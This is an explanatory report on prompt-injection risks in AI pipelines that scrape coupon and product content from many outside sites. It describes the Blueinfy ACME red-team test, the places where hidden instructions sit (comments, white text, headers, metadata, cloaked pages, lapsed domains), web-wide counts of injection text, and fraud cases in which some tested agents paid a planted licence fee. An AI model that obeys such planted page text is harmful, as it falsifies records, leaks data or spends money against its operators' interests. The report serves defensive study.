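# Security Risks in AI Pipelines That Collect Content from Thousands of Outside Sources

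## What does a content pipeline do, and what does it trust?

A content pipeline is a chain of programs that fetches material from outside an organisation, has an AI model read it, and stores the result as database records. Companies use such pipelines to follow competitors' prices, gather news and keep lists of products and offers current. A source is any outside site, feed, document or mailing that the pipeline reads. Other people write the sources and can change them at any time. Anyone who can write to a source can supply text that the model reads, and may use it to falsify a record or reach the systems behind the pipeline.

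*AI Agent Trap*, a July 2026 case study by the security consultancy Blueinfy, describes a pipeline of this kind at a global retailer it calls ACME. ACME's AI agents collected discount coupons from thousands of third-party websites, then summarised, translated and categorised them. Every day the agents processed web pages, PDFs, promotional images, newsletters and marketing copy, and wrote the results to the company's internal database.

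A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of text plausibly, which lets it answer questions, translate and summarise. At any one time, it can only take into account the text in its context window, which has a limited length. When the system processes a coupon page, the window holds the developer's instructions (the prompt) and the text of the page. Both arrive as one sequence, which is why the model can follow a sentence on the page as if it were an instruction. Security researchers use the term "indirect prompt injection" for an attack that reaches a model through the content it processes rather than through its user.

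A tool is a function that the surrounding software lets the model call, such as opening a web address, searching a database or sending an email. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with such tools and chooses its own next step. Many content pipelines only need to call the model once per page, without tools, and collect its answer. A model without tools can do no harm beyond returning a bad record, though other systems may then read that record.

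### Why a model reads the pages

Programmers used to write a parser for each site, a set of fixed rules that pick out the text at a given place in the page's code. *Method for Aggregating Unstructured Data Using LLM* (Lazebnyi, Tereshkina et al., 2026) describes such rules as fast, simple and cheap, but fragile. When a site changes its layout, the rules break and someone has to repair them by hand, and among thousands of sources some layout is always changing. Pages that load their content through scripts also need extra tools.

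The alternative was to pay people. Toloka's *Large-scale coupon collection for leading browser feature* describes crowd workers who visit thousands of sites for a browser maker, copy promotional codes, take a screenshot of each, and then check the codes again. They handle 45,000 codes a month.

A language model handles page layouts it hasn't seen before and needs little setup. Bhardwaj, Diwan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond BeautifulSoup*, found that an agent could complete complex scraping jobs for a novice from as little as a single prompt, with fewer than five corrections. The University of Chicago's *Rakuten LLM Driven Large Scale Scraping and Competitive Marketing Strategy* presents a pipeline that turns raw web pages into structured data for Rakuten Advertising, which runs an affiliate marketplace where publishers earn commission on the sales they refer. The pipeline reduced manual collection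 by roughly 90%.

The review *Web Price Extraction* (2026) calls repeated model calls slow and expensive at scale, so some developers have a model write a parser once and then run it as ordinary code. *Co-Scraper* (2026) does this with a small model and three sample pages. But parsers written by models, too, can lose accuracy when websites change. *LiveWeb-IE* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an average loss of more than 15% in F1 when the same websites had changed their structure. F1 combines the share of wanted values a system finds with the share of its answers that are right.

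This engineering choice also affects security, because a fixed rule copies whatever text is in one spot and cannot follow instructions in it. If a model writes the rule from three pages, only those three pages can influence the model, although the rule will later copy any text that appears in the chosen spot. A pipeline that also summarises and translates, as ACME's did, exposes a model to outside text every day.

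### The stages, and what each one trusts

*Discover.* The pipeline first needs a list of sources. The coupon team described on the Los Angeles Times' *About Us Page* checks affiliate platforms and opens hundreds of brand newsletters a day. Kindred, a company that supplies coupon data, uses affiliate networks, direct feeds from merchants, manual entry through a portal and continuous checks of the web. A source is usually added to the list because it was useful once. From then on, the pipeline trusts that the same party still controls that source.

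In the *fetch* stage, a program downloads each page or opens each mailing. Lazebnyi and colleagues use a light tool for plain pages and a real browser for pages built by scripts. The pipeline trusts the server to send a robot the same page that a shopper would get, and to send a real page at all. The second assumption sometimes fails. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026) gathered about 9 million extraction events from users of an open-source scraping library in 2025. The content that reached the models included error messages and the puzzles that websites use to keep robots out.

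*Convert to text.* Software then strips the page's code down to plain or lightly formatted text. For images and scanned documents, it uses optical character recognition (OCR) to turn pictures of words into text. Instacart's *From Print to Digital* describes how the grocery-delivery company does this with supermarket flyers. An OCR program reads each deal, and a language model receives both the recognised text and the original picture. Adding the OCR text raised the share of products found by 15% on average, and the whole system cut the work on a flyer from three or four hours to about 30 minutes. This step relies on the converted text matching what a person would see. Depending on the converter, a comment in the page's code, a metadata field or white lettering on a white background can survive the conversion even though shoppers never read it. Conversion can also remove the layout that separated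 a merchant's offer from an advertisement or a visitor's remark beside it.

*Extract.* The model receives the text with an output schema, which lists the fields to fill in and the type of value each may hold. Willison (2025), in *Structured data extraction from unstructured content using LLM schemas*, explains that some providers block, at every step, any output that would break the schema, while others show the model the schema and rely on it to comply. In the raw data of Brach and colleagues, 93% of responses fitted their schema. But a response can fit the schema and still contain wrong values. When three of the researchers compared 100 schema-compliant outputs from GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, with the source pages, they had to change 272 of 858 values, or 31.7%.

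In the same data, the median page was about 10 kilobytes and the median response was 134 characters. Nearly everything the model reads is left out of the record, so an employee who looks only at records cannot tell what else a page contained.

*Translate and categorise.* ACME's agents also translated offers into other languages and sorted them into categories. The model's translations and category choices don't appear on the source page, so nobody can check them by searching the page for the same text. A reviewer who doesn't read Polish has to trust the English description of a Polish coupon.

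*Store.* Careful pipelines check a record before saving it. Lazebnyi and colleagues test formats and required fields. They also ask the model the same question several times with different randomness settings and compare the answers. On 1,200 log files, comparing three answers lowered the share of responses with invented content from 18.2% to 3.8%. This method catches the model's random errors but offers little protection against a false statement on the source page, because every run can repeat it. After storage, other systems tend to treat the record as the company's own data. Storage is therefore an important trust boundary, a point where data passes from an untrusted party to a system that acts on it.

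*Use.* Records appear on websites, in advertisements and on dashboards, and other models read them as input. In the Rakuten design, additional agents read the stored results and produce trend analyses and anomaly scores. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Google Ads Automated Promotions* (2026) reported in September that Google Ads extracts offers from advertisers' landing pages and automatically attaches them to eligible ads. By this stage, a person or machine reading a record may see only the database entry, not the page it came from.

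### A sample coupon record

The record below is from an invented merchant. Its fields loosely follow Google's *Promotions data specification*, the format shops use to submit offers to Google.

| Field | Sample value | What the field accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Harlow Boots | A name |
| Code | WALK20 | A short string without spaces |
| Discount | 20 | A whole number from 0 to 100 (per cent) |
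| Expiry | 2026-12-31 | A date |
| Category | Footwear | One entry from a fixed list |
| Description | 20% off walking boots, online only, on orders over £50 | Free text |

Discount, expiry and category are typed fields, which accept only a narrow set of values, so a date field, for example, can't hold a sentence. An attacker can still supply a wrong date, or a discount of 90 where the shop offers 20, and the record will look normal. The description field accepts almost anything, including text addressed to the next model that reads the database. Google's format restricts even its longer text fields, limiting a promotion's title to 60 characters.

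### Three supply chains

ACME's pipeline depends on software components, models and content. Security teams have far better ways to check the software than the content.

Developers build the pipeline from software components, which are packages and services. Teams have long judged these components by who published them, what code they run and whether anyone has altered it. Those signals are already weakening for the newest components. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the security vendor Ox Security analyzed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Ox Security could identify a source owner for 93% of packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, but for only 70% of MCP servers, which supply tools to AI agents.

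Most firms obtain their models from someone else, so models form a supply chain of their own. They can pose conventional security risks. Feldman (2025) points out in *Not All AI BOMs Are Created Equal* that some model files can run arbitrary code when a program loads them. But because a model is a definite object, a company can record which version it uses, keep a copy of a downloaded file and test it before an update.

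Content has none of these safeguards. A coupon page can change several times a day, and it has no version number or publisher's signature over its wording. An encrypted connection shows which domain sent the page, but not who wrote the text on it. The author usually has no obligation to the reader. By contrast, according to Google's *Manage automated promotions*, Google extracts offers and codes from the product pages of participating merchants, regularly checks that they remain valid, and shows them in an account where the merchant can end them. Google knows whose page it is reading, and the merchant can see the result. A collector gathering content from thousands of third-party coupon sites generally has no such relationship with its sources.

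Honest coupon content is also unreliable, so a falsified coupon looks much like an ordinary dead one. SimplyCodes' *Anatomy of a Verdict* describes retailers who withdraw codes without announcement, and puts the share of public codes that are dead, restricted or misleading at 40–60%. Coupono's *Nearly 7 in 10 Online Coupon Codes Don’t Actually Work* (2026) gives a success rate of 31.9% across 47,181 codes listed as active, while CouponDopa's *76% of Coupon Codes Work at Checkout* (2026) gives 76%. All three are coupon businesses publicising their own services, and their figures differ too much for any to be treated as settled. Even the most favourable figure leaves about a quarter of codes failing at checkout.

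Blueinfy recommends an AI bill of materials, which is a list of the components, services and data sources an AI application depends on. Blueinfy adds that the list cannot show whether an attacker could exploit them, and proposes a test to find out.

### The ACME exercise

Blueinfy calls its test an AI Agent Trap simulation, using a term from Google DeepMind, as Blueinfy's *Six Ways the Web Can Hijack Your AI Agent* (2026) acknowledges. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI* summarises the DeepMind paper, which sorts traps by their target: an agent's perception, reasoning, memory or actions, the interactions between agents, or the human supervisor. Franklin, a co-author of the paper, says that every type has documented proof-of-concept attacks, which show that each type can work but not how often it does.

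To simulate an attack on ACME, the testers put coupon material on an outside website, made it look legitimate to human visitors, and hid instructions for the agent in several formats. Blueinfy's list of possible hiding places includes promotional pages, product descriptions, PDFs, brochures, page comments, document metadata, invisible text, text inside coupon images and passages in other languages. ACME's agent then collected the material as it would in production. The testers watched how the agent responded, where the hidden text entered the workflow, how far it spread into later systems and whether existing safeguards stopped it.

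They looked for entry points, openings for prompt injection, failures at trust boundaries and ways to manipulate the model's context. They also looked for possible misuse of tools, contamination of the agent's memory, data leaks, and malicious content that stayed in the company's stored knowledge. Blueinfy lists potential impacts that include manipulated summaries in the database, coupons in the wrong category and corrupted answers from other AI systems downstream. The more serious impacts are leaks of internal information, unintended workflows and contaminated knowledge repositories.

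ACME responded by cleaning incoming content more strictly, isolating untrusted input, validating inputs and outputs before storage, and adding guardrails around important decisions. Blueinfy mainly recommended a normalisation layer, which extracts only the predefined business fields the application needs and treats all other content as untrusted. It also advised keeping outside text separate from the prompt, validating output, using recent models that resist injection better, and repeating the simulation periodically. Some of these measures limit what a model can do after an injection succeeds, while others try to prevent the injection from succeeding, and the two kinds can fail in different ways.

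The case study is limited as evidence. Blueinfy sells this kind of assessment, and it does not name the client or the model, count the traps, or give a success rate for any hiding place. It calls the impacts "potential", so readers cannot tell which occurred during the test and which the testers only thought possible. Its description of the pipeline is easier to accept, because Google, Instacart and the Rakuten project describe systems built from many of the same steps. The fixes have less support, because Blueinfy reports no second test to show whether they worked.

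## Who can put hostile text in the sources, and how common is it?

Blueinfy's testers needed only a page on an outside website to get hidden text into ACME's pipeline. Many other people could do the same, because a website's operator is rarely the only person who writes its pages. Researchers have begun to count how often text aimed at AI systems appears on the public web. They find it on very few sites, and much of it comes from pranksters or site owners who don't want robots to copy their work.

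### Who writes a web page

A site's operator has the most control over it. The operator chooses the visible text, the code beneath it, and the HTTP headers, which are lines of technical information that a server sends before each page and browsers don't display. A fraudster can get this much control by building a site. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two such sites. Their operators had filled the pages with popular search terms so that the sites would rank high in search results and AI agents would find them. A pipeline that uses a search engine to look for new coupon sites could add a site like this to its list.

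Sellers and advertisers write much of the text on marketplaces and job boards. The platform may be well known and well defended, but anyone with a seller's account can publish a product description on it. These contributors usually cannot change the headers or the page's code, so they can only enter text in the fields the platform provides. An advertiser's text appears in a box beside someone else's content, but converting the page to text can remove that separation.

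Commenters usually control even less. Someone who reviews a product or reports whether a discount code worked can often post only plain text, but that is enough to carry hostile instructions to a language model if the pipeline passes it the whole page. Newsletters have a similar weakness, since anyone who learns the address where a pipeline receives them can send email to it.

Many pages also load small programs, called scripts, that other companies supply for advertising, visitor statistics or chat windows. A script that runs in the page can add or replace any text on it. A tool that only downloads the page's code doesn't collect that text, because it doesn't run the script. A pipeline that opens pages in a real browser, as Lazebnyi and colleagues' does, lets the suppliers of those scripts put text into its model's input.

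Someone who breaks into a site gains most of the operator's powers and any reputation the site has. Buying the site's domain name can achieve much the same result.

### How a domain changes hands

Suppose a small coupon site closes and its owner stops paying the yearly fee for its domain name. After a grace period the registry releases the name, and anyone can register it, often for about ten dollars. The buyer points the name at a new server and obtains a new encryption certificate, which certificate authorities issue automatically to whoever controls a domain. Public archives often hold copies of the old pages, so the buyer can put the site back up with small changes. Links from other websites still lead to it. On its next visit, the pipeline receives a valid certificate and pages in the usual layout from the same address, but a stranger now writes the text.

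Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* that in 2022 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million captioned images, by spending $60 on expired domains. For the smaller collection, that is about 40,000 images. The publishers of these collections distribute lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images later, when some of the domains have expired.

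The proposed defence was to publish each address with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Anyone who downloads an altered image can then reject it. This doesn't help a coupon pipeline, which revisits pages because it expects them to change.

Carlini and colleagues also described an attack that depends on timing. Some datasets use copies of Wikipedia made on a predictable schedule. An attacker can edit an article just before it is copied, and the false text stays in the copy even if a volunteer removes it from the live page minutes later. A pipeline that reads a comment section at the same hour each day has the same weakness.

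The best-known takeover of a script supplier happened in 2024. In February, a company called Funnull acquired the domain of Polyfill.io, a free service that supplied code to make modern websites work in old browsers. In June, the security company Sansec reported that the domain was sending malicious code to visitors of the more than 100,000 websites that relied on it. The operators of these sites hadn't changed anything on their own pages. The malicious code redirected some phone users to a betting site. It ran only on certain devices and at certain hours, and stayed inactive when it detected a site administrator. The registrar suspended the domain within days.

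The attackers in that case targeted human visitors, but the same access would have let them insert text for a model to read. A pipeline could check public registration records for changes of ownership, but this offers only partial protection. A domain normally gets a new creation date if it lapses and someone else registers it, but the date stays the same when an owner sells a live domain, as happened with polyfill.io.

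Many domains are for sale. Common Crawl is a non-profit that copies billions of web pages into a public archive, which many researchers in this field use. Its study *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 llms.txt files, in which websites describe themselves to AI systems. Of these, 2.54% advertised the domain for sale. The figure may not hold for the web as a whole, because the registrar GoDaddy places a standard llms.txt file on its parked domains, while most ordinary sites don't have one.

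### Cloaking

Cloaking means sending different visitors different versions of a page from the same URL. A program that requests a page normally identifies itself in the User-Agent field, and the server can also recognise it by its network address or the way it loads pages. Some website owners use cloaking to keep their content away from scrapers, and an attacker can use it to show hostile text only to AI agents.

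Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, found servers that already distinguish AI bots from other visitors. Andrews, who works for the security company Signals Corps, searched a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 archive. In that sample, 139 sites returned a header recording whether the server had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of those sites had classified it as one. A server that detects an AI bot can easily send it a different page, though the headers don't show that any of these sites did.

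Signals Corps also tested the whole attack, according to the Italian technology site ilsoftware.it. Its test server recognised an AI agent and sent it headers containing an instruction to download and run a script. The page itself was the same for everyone, so an employee who opened it in a browser to investigate a strange record would have found nothing wrong.

Andrews recommends checking important sites with the agent's own User-Agent. A company can also fetch the same page twice, once as the agent and once as an ordinary browser, and compare the results. Many differences will be harmless, because shops also vary their pages by country, device and time of day. Saving the exact response the pipeline received also helps, because a cloaked page may look different by the time anyone investigates.

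### The largest count so far

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, April 2026) is the most detailed measurement of how common prompt injection is on the web. The study covered about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24,834,442 hosts. A host is a single server name, such as shop.example.com, so a large site can have several. The researchers compiled 3,963 phrases typical of injection attempts, mostly variations on telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions, and searched every page and header for them.

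A phrase match proves little by itself, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same words. The researchers grouped similar matches and inspected them by hand to determine whether each text was an instruction to a model or only discussed such instructions. In the Common Crawl data, they began with 27,860 matches on 999 hosts and confirmed 12,075 on 285 hosts, so more than seven in ten of the hosts with a match were false alarms. They did not manually check matches in HTTP headers but counted them all as genuine, reasoning that such phrases have no normal use there.

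They found another 3,312 cases through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, for a total of 15,387. They searched these services specifically for injection phrases, so the additional cases show what injections look like but not how common they are. The table below covers only Common Crawl and shows who placed the text.

| Who placed the text | Cases | Pages | Hosts |
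|---|---|---|---|
| Site operators | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| People who post on a platform, for example job advertisements | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| Commenters and other users | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |
| All | 12,075 | 9,676 | 285 |

Commenters account for 81 of the 285 hosts, or 28%, but a much smaller share of the cases, because a commenter usually affects a single page, while an operator can place one sentence in a template and repeat it on thousands. The host column is more useful to a company that wants to know how many of its sources contain such text. Khodayari and colleagues had no separate category for intruders, script suppliers or buyers of old domains, so the operators' share may include text that those groups placed.

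The most common aim was disruption. In 8,469 of the 15,387 cases, the text instructed the model to produce garbage, such as random numbers or endless repetition. The aim was to protect personal information or copyrighted text from reuse in 4,093 cases, and to expose bots in 3,096, for example by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a particular word. Promotion and other attempts to shape reputations made up 1,521 cases, and only 13 were attempts to extract secrets. Some cases had more than one aim, so these figures overlap.

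Khodayari and colleagues classify the garbage instructions as offensive, and the attempts to protect content or identify bots as defensive. The line is hard to draw because data scrapers were the main target, and a site owner who feeds random numbers to a scraper may well see this as self-defence. The motive makes little difference to the company whose pipeline reads the page, since a coupon scraper that followed the instructions could save a random number as a discount either way.

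Coupon pipelines scrape commercial pages. The study found the highest rates of injection among sites ranked between 100,000th and one millionth in popularity, and lower rates among the top 10,000. Shopping, job listings and web hosting were among a few categories with raised rates even on some of the more popular sites. Of the promotional cases, 1,040 promoted particular content or products, but they were on only 35 hosts.

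People rarely see this text. About 70% of the cases were in places that browsers don't display, such as headers, code comments and metadata. Including text concealed by page styling, about 87% of the cases were hidden. The researchers could confirm only 236 cases, or 1.5%, as visible to an ordinary visitor. Most of the rest had disappeared by the time they checked.

Much of the text had been there for a long time. The researchers looked up older copies of the affected Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from three months earlier, 93% already contained an injection, as did 66% of those with a copy from a year earlier. These figures cover only pages that still had the text in October 2025, so they leave out injections that site owners had removed before then. But 34% of 4,608 cases in the displayed part of pages no longer appeared when checked in January 2026,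 about three months after the crawl. Some of those sites had changed their content, and others may have been showing automated browsers a different page.

The wording was also repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the cases into 363 templates, and 54 of these covered 95% of cases. One template appeared on 1,018 hosts, more than three times the number of affected hosts in the whole Common Crawl sample, so most of those hosts must have come from the targeted searches. The repetition could come from shared tools or from people copying a joke or a protective notice from one another. The researchers found no evidence of coordination.

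### Other scans, and the cases of fraud

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (April 2026) reports that Google also searched Common Crawl. Google's researchers looked for known phrases, used the company's Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and reviewed the remaining cases by hand. They found pranks, requests to add helpful context to summaries, attempts to promote a business, and attempts to keep AI agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that streams endless text, which could stall the fetch stage of a pipeline.

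The malicious cases included commands to delete files and attempts to steal data. Google judged most of them unsophisticated and saw little use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published. It also reported that malicious cases increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Because Google published no absolute numbers, the increase could represent a handful of pages or several thousand. Common Crawl's monthly archives vary between two and three billion pages, which could account for part of the change.

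Forcepoint looked for individual cases and did not measure how common they are. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten websites, two of which tried to make AI agents send money. One had a comment in its code with step-by-step directions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. The other used metadata to direct payments to a donation link. Neither would work on an agent without access to a payment account.

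Sewani concludes that criminals are using the technique. The two payment cases support this, but several of the other eight look more like jokes or experiments. One is a request for a poem about corn, another is an instruction to put the word "cows" in every summary, and a third is labelled "AI funnies". A fourth is a request for a secret key, but it also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking puzzle. Sewani also reads the shared wording on different sites as a sign of organised tooling, but Help Net Security noted that neither Forcepoint nor Google had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

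Zscaler's two sites are better evidence of deliberate fraud. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026), a July article with the same title as Zscaler's report, covers both. One site posed as documentation for programming software and contained a hidden message to AI agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence. The page included a card payment link and a cryptocurrency address. Zscaler traced the site to an account on the code-sharing service GitHub with ten repositories that linked to similar websites, so someone had put sustained work into the scheme.

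There is less evidence that it earned anything from AI agents. The cryptocurrency address had received payments, but they were larger than the amount requested on the site, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier scams. The visible page also included a payment request for human developers. In Zscaler's sandbox, 4 of 26 models made the payment when run in an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit.

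The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at a lookalike address. It contained hidden instructions for models to treat that address as official and rank it first. This scheme is closer to what a coupon pipeline does, because it needs no payment tool and succeeds if a model accepts a false statement about who runs a website. None of the 26 models Zscaler tested accepted the fake when they also had the real DeBank site for comparison. Two accepted it when the real site was missing, though other test conditions also differed.

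Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a survey of malicious pages in March 2026. It ranks cases by the harm they would cause if they worked, from nonsense output to destroyed data. One example is a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to get it past an AI reviewer, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working on a system in real use. Instructions to models from website operators can also be harmless, such as the notice at the start of Unit 42's own report telling AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes.

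Among the 217 million responses in the Signals Corps scan, Andrews found 7,959 sites that sent a header intended for AI systems. Most of these headers were routine and only told agents where to find another file, usually an llms.txt. Thirty sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks. The other eight pose little threat across a sample that size, but a pointer to another file can still send an agent to an address that nobody at the company has reviewed.

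Small counts like these are sensitive to false alarms. Common Crawl searched its 584,107 llms.txt files and found ten that matched the strictest definition of an injection. Its staff read all ten and found that only four were genuine: a test by a security researcher, two jokes and a policy page that told the reader to bark like a dog. The others included articles that explain how language models work. Andrews calculated that a detector that checked only header names would have wrongly flagged 910 sites.

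### What the rate means for thousands of sources

In the Common Crawl part of their study, Khodayari and colleagues found injection text on 285 of 24,834,442 hosts, or about one in 87,000. A company can apply this rate to its own list of sources. If a share *p* of all hosts contains such text, the chance that a random selection of *n* hosts includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.0000115, the chance is about 5.6% for 5,000 sources and about 44% for 50,000, and it passes 50% at roughly 60,000.

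The true rate could be much higher or lower than the measured rate, so the table shows how the result changes if the true rate is ten times smaller or larger.

| Number of sources | A tenth of the measured rate | Measured rate | Ten times the measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 11% |
| 5,000 | 0.6% | 5.6% | 44% |
| 50,000 | 5.6% | 44% | 99.7% |

The true rate is probably higher, because the search could find only text that contained one of the known phrases. It missed most text in other languages, unusual wording and anything inside an image. Unit 42 has seen attackers swap letters for lookalikes from other alphabets, which defeats a simple phrase search. Common Crawl doesn't copy pages behind a login, and a cloaking site can send its crawler a clean page. Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their count as a lower bound. The count also comes from a single crawl,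 while a pipeline returns to its sources every day and reads whatever people have added since.

The rate may also be lower, at least for attacks that matter. The text found on the 285 hosts includes pranks, copyright notices and tests for bots. Such text can also be on a page the pipeline never opens, or in a header its software discards before passing the content to the model. Even when the text reaches a model, the model usually ignores it, as Khodayari and colleagues found when they tested a sample.

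The formula also assumes that the sources are selected randomly and independently, which isn't true of any coupon list. Shopping sites seem to have a higher rate. Many coupon sites may also share an owner or load the same script, in which case one decision can affect hundreds of sources at once. For a given average rate, this clustering makes a list less likely to contain any affected source, but increases the damage when it does.

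The overall rate of hostile text on the web doesn't capture the risk from an attacker who targets a particular company, because that attacker needs only one source. Someone who knows which coupon sites ACME reads can wait for one of those domains to lapse and register it, or post an offer on a site that accepts submissions.

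## How does text on a page become an instruction to the model?

Text on a coupon site becomes an instruction only if the pipeline's software passes it to the model and the model acts on it as though the developer had written it. Researchers call this instruction injection, a kind of indirect prompt injection. It depends partly on how language models process text and partly on the software that converts a page before the model reads it.

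### One stream of text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer by repeatedly predicting the next token. In a coupon pipeline, the prompt and the page form a single sequence. Developers usually label which part came from the developer and which came from a web request, but the labels are only more tokens. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the same layers of the network process the whole sequence, and that no hard boundary in the architecture separates instructions from data.

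Companies train their models to prioritize the developer's instructions, which makes a model less likely to obey a command on a web page but doesn't rule it out. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how models internally represent the source of a piece of text and found that the representation followed the text's style rather than its label. A web page command written like a user's request was therefore represented as if it came from the user. One attack in the paper inserted forged passages that imitated a model's own reasoning. It succeeded 60% of the time against leading models, and almost never without the forgery. The attack was built to exploit this weakness, so its success rate is weak evidence about the risk from ordinary web text, but it shows that labels alone don't determine how a model treats the text it reads.

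Coupon pages are full of commands telling shoppers to enter a code or click a button, so a model told to ignore every command on a page could miss text it needs. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, point out that the same sentence can be an attack in one task and a legitimate order in another. In their example, a document asks for a finished report to be sent to an address. An agent asked to summarize the document should report that request, while an agent asked to carry out the document's instructions should follow it. A coupon extractor has to copy "enter WALK20 at checkout" into a record without acting on it. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) therefore also counts it as a failure when a model suppresses commands that the task needs.

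### A formal statement

Let *I* be the developer's instruction, *D* the honest content of the page and *A* the attacker's text. Write *M*(*I*, *D*) for the model's output when nobody interferes, and *D*[*A*] for the page with the attacker's text inside it. The attack succeeds when

*M*(*I*, *D*[*A*]) ≈ *M*(*I* + *A*, *D*)

When the attack works, the output resembles what the model would have produced if the developer had added the attacker's text to the prompt. Suppose an attacker adds text to a page asking for every description to begin with "exclusive". Without that text, the model's description begins "20% off walking boots". If the attack works, it begins with "exclusive", as it would if the developer had asked for that.

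Researchers define a successful attack in slightly different ways. *TopicAttack* (2025) counts an attack as successful if the answer to the injected instruction appears anywhere in the output, even when the model also finishes its original task. In *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs*, the attacker's goal is an output that follows the injected text instead of the task. A coupon record that is correct except for one added word could count as a successful attack by one standard but not the other, so success rates from different studies are hard to compare.

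Chance also plays a part, because a model can give different answers to the same input. The survey *SoK* (2026) writes the attacker's problem as a search over all possible texts for the one most likely to succeed:

max over *A* of Pr[*M*(*I*, *D*[*A*]) achieves the attacker's aim]

If a developer tests one wording of an attack a hundred times and it fails every time, the result applies only to that wording, and an attacker can choose another.

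### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Security engineers have dealt with a similar-looking problem for nearly 30 years. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly written shop website might build a command by pasting in a visitor's search words, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change the command and read or alter the whole database. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with an empty slot and supplies the visitor's words separately as a value. The database then cannot treat anything the visitor types as part of the command.

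The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 against expecting an equivalent of parameterised queries for language models. Its technical director for platforms research, David C, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a database handles commands and values differently, and a parameterised query enforces that difference. A language model doesn't distinguish between them, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate hides a sentence in their CV asking for approval. The recruiter's software has no way to pass in the CV that prevents the model from treating that sentence as an instruction.

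Developers can train a model to prefer the prompt, mark outside text as data or try to detect attacks. David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none. They can lower the risk, but prompt injection may never have a complete fix. David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges can trick into using them on their behalf. Developers can normally repair such a program, but David C thinks they have to assume that a model will remain open to confusion and limit the harm it can do.

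This argument is about what can be guaranteed, and it doesn't show that attacks usually work. It also applies only to the model. Typed fields outside the model still limit the form of the answer, whatever the page contains.

### What conversion does to hidden text

Attack text has to reach the model to have any effect. The place where it sits in a page or file is called a carrier, and the conversion step largely determines which carriers' text reaches the model.

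A web page's code contains text, the tags around it and styling rules that tell the browser how to display it. A simple text extractor collects the text between the tags and ignores the styling. It drops comments in the code because they aren't part of the page's text. But it keeps a paragraph written in white on a white background, and without the colour that paragraph looks like any other.

Saxton tested this in September 2026 with a fake council page about bin collections (*Hidden prompts in web content*, 2026). The page listed an annual subscription at £52 and contained six instructions to AI readers, one in a visible note and five hidden in a comment, an undisplayed block, white text, an image's alternative text and a one-pixel element. The instructions were to write a file, run a command, create a task, email configuration files to an outside address, start another agent and report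 that the subscription was free.

The comment and the alternative text never reached the model. The other four instructions reached it as ordinary page text, alongside the collection days. Saxton then asked about the bins in three ways, including through a research agent that could run commands and send email. Each time, the system gave the right price, listed the four instructions as untrusted and followed none of them. The result is good, but Saxton tested only one page on a home system and doesn't rely on the models responding the same way to the next page.

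The table shows how common conversion methods usually treat each carrier in a web page. Tools differ, so a company needs to check its own.

| Carrier | Plain-text extraction | Page code given to the model | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden element, such as white, tiny or off-screen text | Often kept, with no sign that it was hidden | Kept, often with the styling that hides it | Usually absent |
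| Comment | Dropped | Kept | Absent |
| Metadata and structured data | Usually dropped unless software reads it separately | Kept | Absent |
| Alternative text and other attributes | Usually dropped | Kept | Absent |
| HTTP header | Dropped | Dropped unless software adds the full server response | Absent |
| Text added by a script | Kept only if a browser has run the script | Kept only if a browser has run the script | Kept if visible |

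The developer of a coupon pipeline has good reason to read JSON-LD, a structured data format that many shops use to give search engines product names, prices and other details in labeled fields. Zscaler found that the fraudsters behind the fake software documentation had used JSON-LD too. It warns that some agents may give such fields more weight than ordinary page text, though this varies between systems.

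Converting a page to Markdown, a simple text format, doesn't necessarily remove HTML comments. On GitHub, people see a formatted page, while coding agents often receive the raw Markdown. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub. After filtering, 4.9 million, or 3.4%, contained text that agents receive but people don't see. This count includes every kind of hidden text, so the fact that text is hidden is only weak evidence of an attack.

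Some extractors try to keep only the main article and discard menus and other repeated material, but they don't reliably remove text written by visitors. When *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) replaced reader comments in saved web pages with planted text and ran one such extractor, 71.9% of the planted comments survived.

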